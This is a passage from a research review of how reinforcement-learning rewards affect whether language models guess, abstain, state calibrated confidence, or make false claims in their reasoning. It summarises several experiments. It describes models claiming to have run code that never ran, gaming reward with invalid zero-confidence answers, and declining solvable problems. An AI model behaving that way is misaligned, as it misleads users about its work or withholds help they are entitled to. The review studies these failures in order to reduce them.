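Under 0/1 reward, the update makes a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance less likely by the same amount. But the model has to decide whether to answer before it can be right or wrong, so rewarding correct answers also reinforces the decision that led to the wrong ones. The two correct and four wrong attempts have a total advantage of 2 × 0.75 − 4 × 0.25 = +0.5, while the two abstentions have a total of −0.5. The update therefore favours attempting the question, even though two out of three attempts failed.

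The penalty swaps the totals, giving −0.5 for attempting the question and +0.5 for abstaining. This agrees with the threshold, because a penalty of 1 requires half the attempts to succeed and only a third did. A penalty of 0.5 would make the two totals equal. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of these numbers but not their signs.

An abstention that scores 0 has an advantage of minus the group's average reward. If correct answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, this average is the share of correct answers. Training therefore discourages abstention most strongly on questions the model often gets right, where this does little harm. The pressure against abstaining weakens as the share of correct answers falls, although dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards restores some of it.

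A group in which every reward is 0 provides no training signal, so outcome reward alone never punishes a model for admitting that a question is impossible. If training still makes the model stop admitting this, the change must have spread from questions it sometimes solves. Such spread is likely, because the model uses the same parameters to decide whether to answer both kinds of question, and a problem with a missing condition can look much like a hard one. A model that could reliably tell them apart might learn to attempt every solvable problem and still decline the impossible ones.

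A developer can discourage guessing by including unanswerable questions in training and giving a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on them. If six of eight replies to such a question attempt an answer and two abstain, the abstentions have an advantage of +0.75 and the attempts −0.25. This works only if the model already abstains sometimes. If all eight replies attempt an answer, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

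### The Hallucination Tax experiment

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested both halves of this account by training models with and without unanswerable problems. They used four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B had not.

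The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 mathematics problems, largely from competitions. The team set 300 aside for evaluation and trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each answer's reward with a prediction from a second trained network instead of a group average. The worked example therefore does not apply exactly, but the incentive is the same, because PPO also reinforces responses that earn more reward than predicted.

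To make unanswerable problems, the team asked OpenAI's o3-mini to alter DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways:

- It could remove a necessary condition.
- It could make a condition vague, for example by replacing the set of whole numbers from 1 to 2015 with "some positive integers".
- It could add a condition that conflicts with real-world logic.
- It could ask about something the problem never mentions.
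- It could delete the question itself.

The model chose whichever change suited the problem, and could refuse if none did. The team called the result Synthetic Unanswerable Math, or SUM.

Every prompt included an instruction to write "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. On an answerable problem, the reward was 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On an unanswerable problem, it was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The standard version of the training contained no unanswerable problems, so writing "I don't know" never earned a reward.

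After standard training, all four models abstained less on three sets of unanswerable questions. On UMWP, a set of human-checked math word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 30% of problems before training and 8% afterwards. The abstract reports that the largest relative declines were more than 80%, but the models' average abstention rates were already low before training, between 0 and about 20%.

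Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones had a much larger effect. Each arrow in the table goes from the result of standard training to the result with the replacement. SelfAware contains factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live. The last column is a simple average of the accuracies that Shi and colleagues reported on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Abstention, UMWP | Abstention, SelfAware | Abstention, SUM test set | Mean accuracy, solvable mathematics |
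|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.53 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.49 → 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.00 → 0.75 | 0.34 → 0.32 |

This is good evidence that the incentive matters. Both versions started from the same model and used the same algorithm, and nine-tenths of the training problems were of the same kind. One weakness is that the questions changed along with the reward, but the models would have learned little from unanswerable questions if no response to them earned a reward. The decline from 30% to 8% is weaker evidence, because a model might abstain less after any long training on solvable math problems, and the team did not train a comparison copy with random rewards.

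The smallest model's abstention rate on the SUM test set rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. One likely reason is that it almost never wrote "I don't know" on a mathematics problem, so it almost never earned the reward for doing so. Results with other proportions of unanswerable problems fit this explanation. With 10% unanswerable problems, the small model's average abstention rate across the three sets was still around 0.15, but with 30% it was about 0.9, perhaps because the model had more chances to happen to abstain and be rewarded. The two instruction-tuned models often reached their final level within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150.

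Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones lowered average accuracy on solvable problems by two to four percentage points. The largest drop was ten points, for the small model on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, a test of only 40 problems that the team ran eight times. Larger proportions lowered accuracy further. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 and Llama's from 0.36 to 0.25.

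Mislabelled problems may account for part of this loss. Two members of the team checked 300 of o3-mini's alterations by hand and judged 86.93% of them valid. If the sample was typical, about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable training problems were faulty, or about 1.3% of all training problems at a 10% replacement rate and 6.5% at 50%. Where a faulty problem still had an answer, the model received a reward of 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for solving it. Deciding whether a competition problem is still solvable is hard, and the two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. All 246 test problems had passed human checks.

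The results on factual questions are less conclusive. Training on altered mathematics problems made the models abstain on SelfAware questions about aliens, and Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the SelfAware questions in the test were all unanswerable, and all five accuracy tests were mathematical. A model that said "I don't know" to every question outside mathematics would therefore have scored a perfect 1.00 on SelfAware without losing accuracy on the other tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.99. To rule out this explanation, the team would have had to include factual questions that the model could answer.

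The scoring also counted only one form of abstention, the words "I don't know" in the answer box. If a model explained that the problem lacked a condition but wrote something else in the box, it counted as having answered. An abstention rate near zero therefore doesn't mean the model invented an answer every time.

In one of the paper's examples, a model does invent a premise. The altered problem says that someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17, but it no longer says that the integers start at 1. The model with standard training assumed that there were 18 numbers, which the problem does not state, and answered 37. The model that had trained on unanswerable problems answered "I don't know" and wrote that infinitely many combinations were possible. But only four erased numbers fit the conditions: 7, 21, 37 and 40. The abstention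 was correct but the reason for it was false, and the reward would have been the same if the reason had been true.

### Abstention at each stage of training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same loss in models that other developers had trained, whereas the Hallucination Tax experiment used training runs designed for the purpose. The benchmark's 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, questions whose answers have changed since the model's training, and science problems with the context removed. A small language model judges whether each reply abstains, and its judgments matched human labels in 88% of the cases the team checked.

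The most relevant results concern Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released copies from successive stages of training. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was first trained to imitate example responses, then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally trained using PPO with a verifier's reward for mathematics and for following checkable instructions. The first two stages made the model abstain more often on most kinds of unanswerable question, but the verifier stage made it abstain less often. Results for the 70-billion-parameter version were consistent with these.

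This before-and-after comparison links the decline to the verifier stage, but it can't isolate the effect of the reward because no copy of the model went through the same stage with a different reward. Some of Tülu 3's loss of abstention also came earlier. Abstention fell sharply in the imitation stage on problems that lacked necessary context, the type most like the SUM problems. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest this happened because the example responses contained too few such problems.

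The paper's better-known finding is that reasoning training reduces abstention by 24% on average. The figure comes from comparing a Llama model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the ordinary Llama 3.3, and the reasoning model s1.1 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning traces, not by earning rewards. Outcome rewards could still have caused the drop indirectly, if the traces came from a model that had learned from such rewards to answer everything. But fine-tuning on examples that always end in an answer could equally have caused it, so the 24% figure does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

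Letting these models reason longer did not restore abstention. The team capped s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, accuracy on solvable problems rose, while abstention stayed level on altered grade-school problems and fell on UMWP. Experiments with o1's reasoning setting gave mixed results. The team suspects that the models' rewards favoured definite answers, but it did not observe the training.

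### From guessing to confident guessing

Even if outcome reward explains why models guess, it does not necessarily explain why they present guesses as facts. A verifier that checks only for the correct date would give "possibly 7 March, but I'm not sure" the same reward as "7 March", which permits a confident tone without directly rewarding it.

Outcome-based training can still favour a confident tone indirectly, because most 0/1 graders accept only a specific answer. The 2025 preprint from OpenAI contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The model may have grounds only for the vaguer answer, but a grader that requires the exact day gives that answer no credit. Training then rewards unsupported precision, which readers are likely to take as a sign of knowledge. Some graders also mark an answer wrong if it expresses doubt or asks for clarification,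 which penalises caution directly.

The position of the caveat may matter too. Suppose a model answers a question eight times. Four replies open with "I'm not sure, but" and one of them is correct, while four open without it and two of them are correct. Under 0/1 reward the mean is 0.375, so the cautious replies have a total advantage of −0.5 and the others +0.5. The update therefore makes the cautious opening less likely, because the model expressed doubt more often when it was about to be wrong. A caveat that comes after the answer should avoid this penalty on average, because the answer has already determined the reward. This follows from the way GRPO assigns credit, but the Hallucination Tax experiment cannot test it, because the team scored only the answer box.

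Some evidence suggests that models still register doubt when they stop reporting it. When Kirichenko and colleagues gave their judge the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the final answers were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain explicitly when it isn't. Both results are consistent with training that scores the final answer and gives no reward for reporting doubt. They don't show that reward is the cause, because the reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* whose training is public had learned by imitation.

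The preprint's evidence on calibration is less relevant than it looks. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. That reinforcement learning relied on human preferences, not mainly on a verifier. The charts also measure the probabilities the model assigned to options A to D, which can be badly calibrated whether or not the model writes in a confident tone.

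A developer who wants a model to report its uncertainty can make the reward depend on stated confidence as well as correctness. When a verifier gives 0/1 reward for correctness alone, that reward explains why the model answers rather than abstains much better than it explains why the model sounds confident. A confident tone itself earns reward only if the grader responds to it, as the human judges in Wen and colleagues' experiment did when they accepted wrong answers backed by invented evidence.

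## Do rewards for admitting ignorance reduce fabrication?

If a model guesses because a wrong answer is penalized no more than "I don't know", penalizing wrong answers more should reduce guessing. Several teams have tested this by changing the reward while keeping the rest of the training largely the same. Models that were rewarded more for abstaining than for answering wrongly gave far fewer false answers. They also gave fewer correct answers, and a few stopped answering almost entirely.

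### A neutral score for "I don't know"

The simplest reward for admitting ignorance gives 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared it with a binary reward that gave −1 for everything except a correct answer. In GRPO, this is equivalent to the usual 0/1 reward.

The team trained two open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three similar sets, with and without documents found by a search system. A language model graded the answers. The table gives percentages averaged over the four sets. The models abstained on the remaining questions.

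| Model | Documents | Wrong: before training | Wrong: binary | Wrong: three-way | Correct: before training | Correct: binary | Correct: three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 61.4 | 70.6 | 12.9 | 22.7 | 28.6 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 53.1 | 63.3 | 20.5 | 32.1 | 36.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | 46.5 | 50.1 | 14.6 | 38.6 | 47.9 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | 54.1 | 47.7 | 18.8 | 37.7 | 52.2 | 44.4 |

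Without documents, the binary reward made both models give more wrong answers than they had before training, as the guessing hypothesis predicts. Nearly all of the increase came from the models no longer declining to answer. Llama declined about 15% of the questions before training and none afterwards, while the share of its answers that were wrong hardly changed (62% before, 63% after). With documents, Llama gave fewer wrong answers under the binary reward, probably because it got better at finding the right answers in the text. Whether a binary reward increases false answers therefore depends on how much the model can learn about answering correctly.

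The three-way reward cut wrong answers sharply in every row, but accuracy was six to ten percentage points lower than with the binary reward. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama abstained 84.5% of the time after three-way training, while the binary version answered nearly all of them wrong. The reward should make abstention depend on difficulty in this way, because with a penalty of 1, GRPO reinforces abstention only on questions that the model gets wrong more often than right.

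### Raising the penalty

A stronger incentive to abstain has a larger effect, as expected. Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with abstention rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, keeping 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 25% or 75%, respectively, compared with 50% for the neutral reward. As the threshold rose, abstentions on CRAG rose from 15.4% to 24.0% to 33.7%, and wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%.

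Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varied the penalty over a wider range. In their scheme a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points, and abstaining scores zero. They first trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on puzzles in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong. It abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easy ones. The run without a penalty needed slightly different training settings to control the answer format, so it is not a perfect baseline.

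The effect also appeared when the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B was tested on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and correct ones only from 88.6% to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34.39% of the problems and solved only about 63%. Compared with no penalty, the small penalty prevented about five errors for each correct answer lost, while the large one prevented about one error for every three correct answers lost. The larger penalty might be worthwhile in medicine, but it would be a poor trade for homework. The team picked the best saved copy of each model using the same problems on which it reported results, which may have inflated the scores.

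Under OpenAI's proposal for behavioral calibration, a single model would adjust to whatever penalty the user states. This would be more convenient than training a separate model for each penalty, but so far it has worked less well. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty during training and stated it in each prompt, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. They also report that a model from another team's work on behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning did not adapt to the threshold in its prompt, even though it had been trained with one there.

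Mohamadi and colleagues tested eleven commercial and open models without training them further. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when the prompt announced a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The team concludes that prompts cannot override training that rewards any answer over none. That conclusion is too strong as a general rule, since prompting did change GPT-5-mini's behavior. It almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit.

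### Abstaining too much

A grader that can check answers still can't check "I don't know", because it can't determine whether the model could have solved the problem. If abstaining gets a higher reward than the model's early attempts, the model may stop attempting problems before it learns to solve any.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, predict when rewarding abstention will lead a model to abstain from most problems. Suppose that a correct answer earns $r$, an abstention earns $b$ and a wrong answer earns nothing, and that a share $p$ of the model's attempts are correct before training. Attempting a problem then earns more on average than abstaining when $pr > b$. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, $p$ was 0.701, so the model should keep answering as long as an abstention earns less than about 70% of the reward for a correct answer. None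 of the runs that started with $pr > b$ collapsed, which for this task means answering at most a fifth of the problems by the end. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a run that starts with $pr$ slightly below $b$ can still recover if the model's attempts improve before abstentions replace them.

The puzzle experiment may show the same race. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected reward only if the model is at least 91% likely to be right. Abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% around step 80 of training, then fell back to 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the threshold is 95%, and the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

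A poor grader can cause a similar collapse. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model grader with a rule-based one, Llama's reported scores imply that it answered only 3.6% of the CRAG questions and got all of those wrong. A model can therefore have the lowest hallucination rate in these experiments and still be useless. A plausible reason Llama answered so rarely is that a simple rule rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference, so answering seldom earns a reward.

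Even models that keep answering may decline problems they could solve. Mohamadi and colleagues took the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 and asked it again whenever it abstained, up to 64 attempts in total. Its share of correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had at first declined.

One remedy is to penalize needless abstention. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on a mixture of solvable and unanswerable questions. On solvable questions, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know". Without that penalty, it said "I don't know" to 36.2% of the solvable questions and answered 46.1% correctly. With the penalty, it said "I don't know" to 20.4% and answered 57.2% correctly. The penalty also lowered correct abstentions on unanswerable questions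 from 82.4% to 68.1%, still far above the 9.4% before training.

This reward addresses a narrower kind of ignorance than the three-way reward because it only teaches a model to notice when a question has no answer. If a question has an answer that the model doesn't know, "I don't know" scores worse than a wrong guess, so the incentive to guess is even stronger than under a 0/1 reward.

### Rewarding honest confidence

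A developer can also let the model answer everything but make it state how likely each answer is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method they call RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. It uses the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of probability forecasts. The score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. RLCR subtracts it from the usual reward for correctness:

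$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the model's stated confidence between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. Its average reward depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.00 |
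| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The honest figure earns the most. For an answer with chance $p$ of being right, the average reward works out to

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the reward. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so a model can't increase its reward by choosing a worse answer that it can be more certain about.

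Small changes to the reward can remove that last property. A logarithmic score also makes honest confidence optimal, but it penalizes uncertainty so heavily that an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0. Damani and colleagues trained a model with this rule on a toy task of predicting which of five options would come next. It learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the model trained with the Brier score got 34.4% right. The logarithmic version did not do this on ordinary questions. But when they removed the correctness term and rewarded only a good Brier score, accuracy on ordinary questions also fell to zero, because the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

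The main experiment used the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B model and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. To make some questions uncertain, the team removed one needed paragraph from a third of them and both from another third. The team trained one copy of the model with GRPO on correctness alone and another on the RLCR reward. On test questions with all the facts present, the correctness-only copy got 63.0% right and the RLCR copy 62.1%. Expected calibration error was 0.37 for the correctness-only copy and 0.03 for the RLCR copy. The correctness-only copy gave almost every answer a confidence above 90%.

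Part of this gap could have come from the prompts, because only the RLCR model had practiced analyzing its uncertainty and stating it as a number. When the team asked the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its error fell only to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without the analysis, so the reward evidently mattered much more than the prompt.

### New subjects

RLCR improved calibration less on subjects outside the training data. Across six other datasets, the pretrained model had an average calibration error of 0.40. Training on HotpotQA with a binary correctness reward raised the error to 0.46, while training with RLCR lowered it to 0.21, which is still large. The increase supports the claim that a binary reward can make a model more overconfident.

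The average also hides poor calibration on some tests. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model got only 12.1% right and had a calibration error of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it got 91.3% right, but its calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. The correctness-only model had a lower error there because it was nearly always certain and nearly always right.

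In a separate experiment on mathematics, the team first had the model imitate some analyses of uncertainty and then trained it with RLCR. Calibration improved, but accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the model rewarded only for correctness. Part of the gap arose because the model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer box. A one-line instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

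Abstention learned on one kind of question also transfers unevenly to other kinds. After three-way training on factual questions, Llama made slightly fewer errors on grade-school mathematics (12.7%, down from 16.3%) and still abstained on only 2.7% of the problems. A version trained by imitation to say "I don't know" to questions beyond its knowledge abstained on 91.3% of the same problems. The model trained by Liang and colleagues correctly abstained on 40.1% of multiple-choice questions unlike those in its training, up from 30.0%, a much smaller gain than on their own test.

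### Does the model still make things up?

Such training may teach a model when to say "I don't know" without making it less likely to fabricate when it does answer. Some results support this. Without documents, Wei and colleagues' two models were wrong on about 40% of the questions they still answered after three-way training. That share is well below what it was before training, but abstaining on the hardest questions would lower it even if the models answered the rest exactly as before.

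Damani and colleagues came closer to a direct test. They trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for an error, then told it never to abstain. It was still very overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, only a little better than the 0.37 of the model rewarded only for correctness. This suggests that learning to abstain does not teach a model to express doubt in other ways, but the test isn't conclusive, because the abstention model had never been trained to state a numerical confidence.

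RLCR has the opposite limitation. A guess whose stated confidence matches its probability $p$ of being correct earns $p^2$ on average, which is above zero for any guess that could be right. The reward therefore still encourages the model to invent an answer, as long as it labels the answer as unlikely. A birthday given with 1% confidence is hardly a fabrication in the sense of a claim stated as fact, but it becomes one if the software hides the confidence or the user ignores it.

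Explanations can be unreliable even when the decision to abstain is right. Liang and colleagues gave a reward of 0.3 for answering "I don't know" to an unanswerable question, and another 0.7 if a second model judged that the reply correctly identified what was missing. A model trained with this reward alone abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained why on only 8.5%. A model that first imitated 4,600 worked examples abstained on 68.1% and correctly explained why on 55.1%. The reward taught the model to abstain, but it learned to explain why mainly from the examples. Some of the incorrect explanations may have been vague rather than invented, but a correct "I don't know" is still weak evidence that the rest of the reply has any basis.

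### From cure to cause

The comparison between binary and three-way rewards is good evidence that the reward controls how often a model guesses, because both versions of each model started from the same parameters and used the same algorithm and questions. But it does not prove that the missing penalty caused the guessing, since a penalty can also suppress errors with other causes.

Llama's results without documents show how large this difference can be. The binary reward raised wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3%, while the three-way reward lowered them to 20.5%. Binary training accounts for only 10 of the about 43 percentage points between the two rewards. The other 33 reflect errors Llama already made before the experiment. Those errors may come from pretraining, or from earlier training by Llama's developer that also rewarded guessing, and the three-way reward's success doesn't show which.

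Methods that don't use rewards can also reduce guessing. Putting five examples in the prompt, one of them an unanswerable question, raised the rate of correct abstentions in Liang and colleagues' starting model from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training. When Qwen answered without documents, imitation training reduced its wrong answers from 61.4% to 11.3%, slightly lower than the three-way reward did, although its correct answers fell to 9.8%. The success of a penalty therefore doesn't prove that guessing came from a missing penalty, since by the same reasoning these results would prove that it came from missing examples.

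The direct comparisons between rewards in these experiments also cover only models of up to about 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues applied the three-way reward to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with documents, and its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% with almost no change in accuracy. The improvement was smaller than in the 8-billion-parameter model. There was no binary-reward version for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much a binary reward would have increased guessing at that size.

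## Do false statements in the reasoning survive because nothing penalises them?

Rewarding abstention changes whether a model answers, but not necessarily what it writes in its reasoning. A trace that ends in the right answer may contain the sentence "I checked this with a short program" when no program ran. GRPO reinforces that sentence along with the rest of the trace. It also makes the sentence less likely when it appears in traces that fail, so whether the sentence becomes more common depends on which effect is stronger.

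### When a false claim spreads

Suppose half of a model's traces for a question contain a certain false claim. If 60% of those traces reach a correct answer and 50% of the others do, the average reward is 0.55. The traces with the claim then have a mean advantage of +0.05 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so training makes the claim more common. Changing only the success rate of the traces with the claim gives the following results.

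| Success with the claim | Success without it | Mean advantage of traces with the claim | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | +0.05 | Spreads |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No average push |
| 40% | 50% | −0.05 | Becomes rarer |

If a share $f$ of the traces contain the claim, and traces succeed at rate $a$ with it and $b$ without it, the mean advantage of the traces that contain it is

$$(1-f)(a-b)$$

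The absence of a penalty can therefore explain why a false claim persists, but not why it becomes more common, which requires $a$ to be larger than $b$. Because the comparison is between answers to the same question, a claim is not reinforced just for appearing mostly on easy questions. If every trace for a question contains the claim, $f$ is 1 and the mean advantage is zero.

A false claim can appear more often in successful reasoning without contributing to the success. Suppose a model gets more answers right when it checks its work, and it begins a third of its checks by falsely claiming to have run a program. If the checks work equally well with or without the false claim, training will make checking more common and leave the share with false claims at a third, so false claims will also become more common.

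These are averages. In a single group of 16 traces, half of them containing the claim, chance alone typically moves the mean advantage by about 0.12, more than twice the effect in the example.

Some measurements are consistent with flawed reasoning persisting during training without becoming more common among correct answers. *FAPO* (2025) describes "flawed positives", traces that reach the right answer through unreliable reasoning. With a 32-billion-parameter model as judge, it found them in 20–40% of the correct traces from several language models, before any further reinforcement learning. In a simulation of training, they stayed near 30% of correct traces while accuracy rose. Even at that constant share, more flawed traces could be rewarded, since doubling accuracy from 40% to 80% would raise flawed positives from 12% to 24% of all traces. The simulation used a model's accuracy on a problem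 to represent training progress, so it is weaker evidence than following a real run.

Outcome reward can credit the wrong steps in failed traces as well as correct ones. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) reports an experiment with two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models. The researchers kept the first 90% of the thinking from a correct trace and had the model rewrite the rest. Some of the new endings were wrong, which suggests that the original success involved a guess. According to the paper, short correct traces are especially likely to get too much credit. Many incorrect traces contained thinking that was on course for the right answer, and outcome reward makes those sound steps less likely.

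### Pretending to run code

Transluce suggested that pretending to run code might help a model organise its thinking, and so raise its accuracy on some training tasks. If so, $a$ is larger than $b$ for the false claim that the model ran code.

Part of this explanation is plausible. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) describes training a model to work out what a program would print, so that it can simulate its own solutions to programming-contest problems. The model first imitates step-by-step descriptions of programs running, then earns +1 for predicting the output correctly and −1 otherwise. Tracing a program without running it can evidently be useful to a language model.

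But a model can do that work without falsely claiming to have run the code. "Following the loop by hand, the total comes to 12" and "I ran the code and it printed 12" may introduce identical reasoning. If the benefit comes from following the loop, both versions receive the same reward, and training doesn't favour the false one over the honest one. The benefit of simulation could still make the false version more common overall, as in the example of the dishonest checks. To show that the false claim itself increases reward, a developer would have to compare traces that contain the same working with and without the claim that the code was run.

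Outcome reward doesn't always encourage reasoning in code. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), rewarding correct answers to logic puzzles made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often, whereas random rewards and rewards for correct formatting had no significant effect. The paper attributes the drop to the correct-answer reward moving the model towards reasoning in ordinary language. Llama hardly used code before or after training.

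Another Qwen model may be an exception to the rule that a habit needs some link with success to spread. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on 500 competition problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, may amplify whatever the model already tends to do, in this case reasoning in code. If so, a false claim could spread the same way. This explanation is disputed. The model may have seen the test problems before, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of them from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. Other researchers calculate that the bias from clipping is too small to matter. None of these experiments counted how often the model claimed to have run the code it wrote.

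### Evidence that outcome reward improves reasoning

For most false steps, the natural expectation is that $a$ is smaller than $b$, because a mistake in the working usually makes the answer more likely to be wrong. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn this into a theorem. (This is a different team from the one that studied how RLHF misleads human judges.) They call a trace correct if its reasoning is accurate and complete. Let $p_c$ be the share of correct traces, $\alpha$ the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the same chance for a flawed one, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the expected advantages are

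$$\text{correct reasoning: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed reasoning: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With $p_c = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.3$, these are +0.61 and −0.61. Training therefore favours correct reasoning even though the verifier never checks it.

The theorem assumes that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and Wen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. A model may have picked up a bias in pretraining that happens to produce right answers, and reinforcement learning would then strengthen that bias. The assumption is also about whole traces, so flawed traces can do worse on average even if one kind of falsehood within them, such as an invented program run, does no harm.

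Their experiments on hard problems support the theorem. The team compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made from it by reinforcement learning with a verifier. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each trace several times. With enough attempts, the pretrained model caught up on the usual measure, Pass@K, which is the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts reaches the right answer. When the team also required correct reasoning, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the pretrained model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier mathematics tests and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

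The team also repeated the training to see when the improvement appeared. The share of correct answers with sound reasoning began to rise in the first few training steps and kept rising, which is direct evidence against the idea that outcome reward generally fills traces with false steps. However, the judge was a language model and might have been more likely to accept the trained model's traces because they were tidier, though the researchers checked some of its harder decisions by hand.

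After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial fraction of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. The theorem explains why progress should stall on these questions. If flawed traces reach the right answer 98% of the time and correct ones always do, $\alpha-\beta$ is only 0.02, and the reward barely distinguishes them. False steps should therefore survive longest on questions that the model can answer despite them.

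### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

In the extreme case, the answer doesn't depend on the trace at all. To test how often this happens, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 40 tasks, including geometry, puzzles and matrix operations, with a reward for the final answer (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026).

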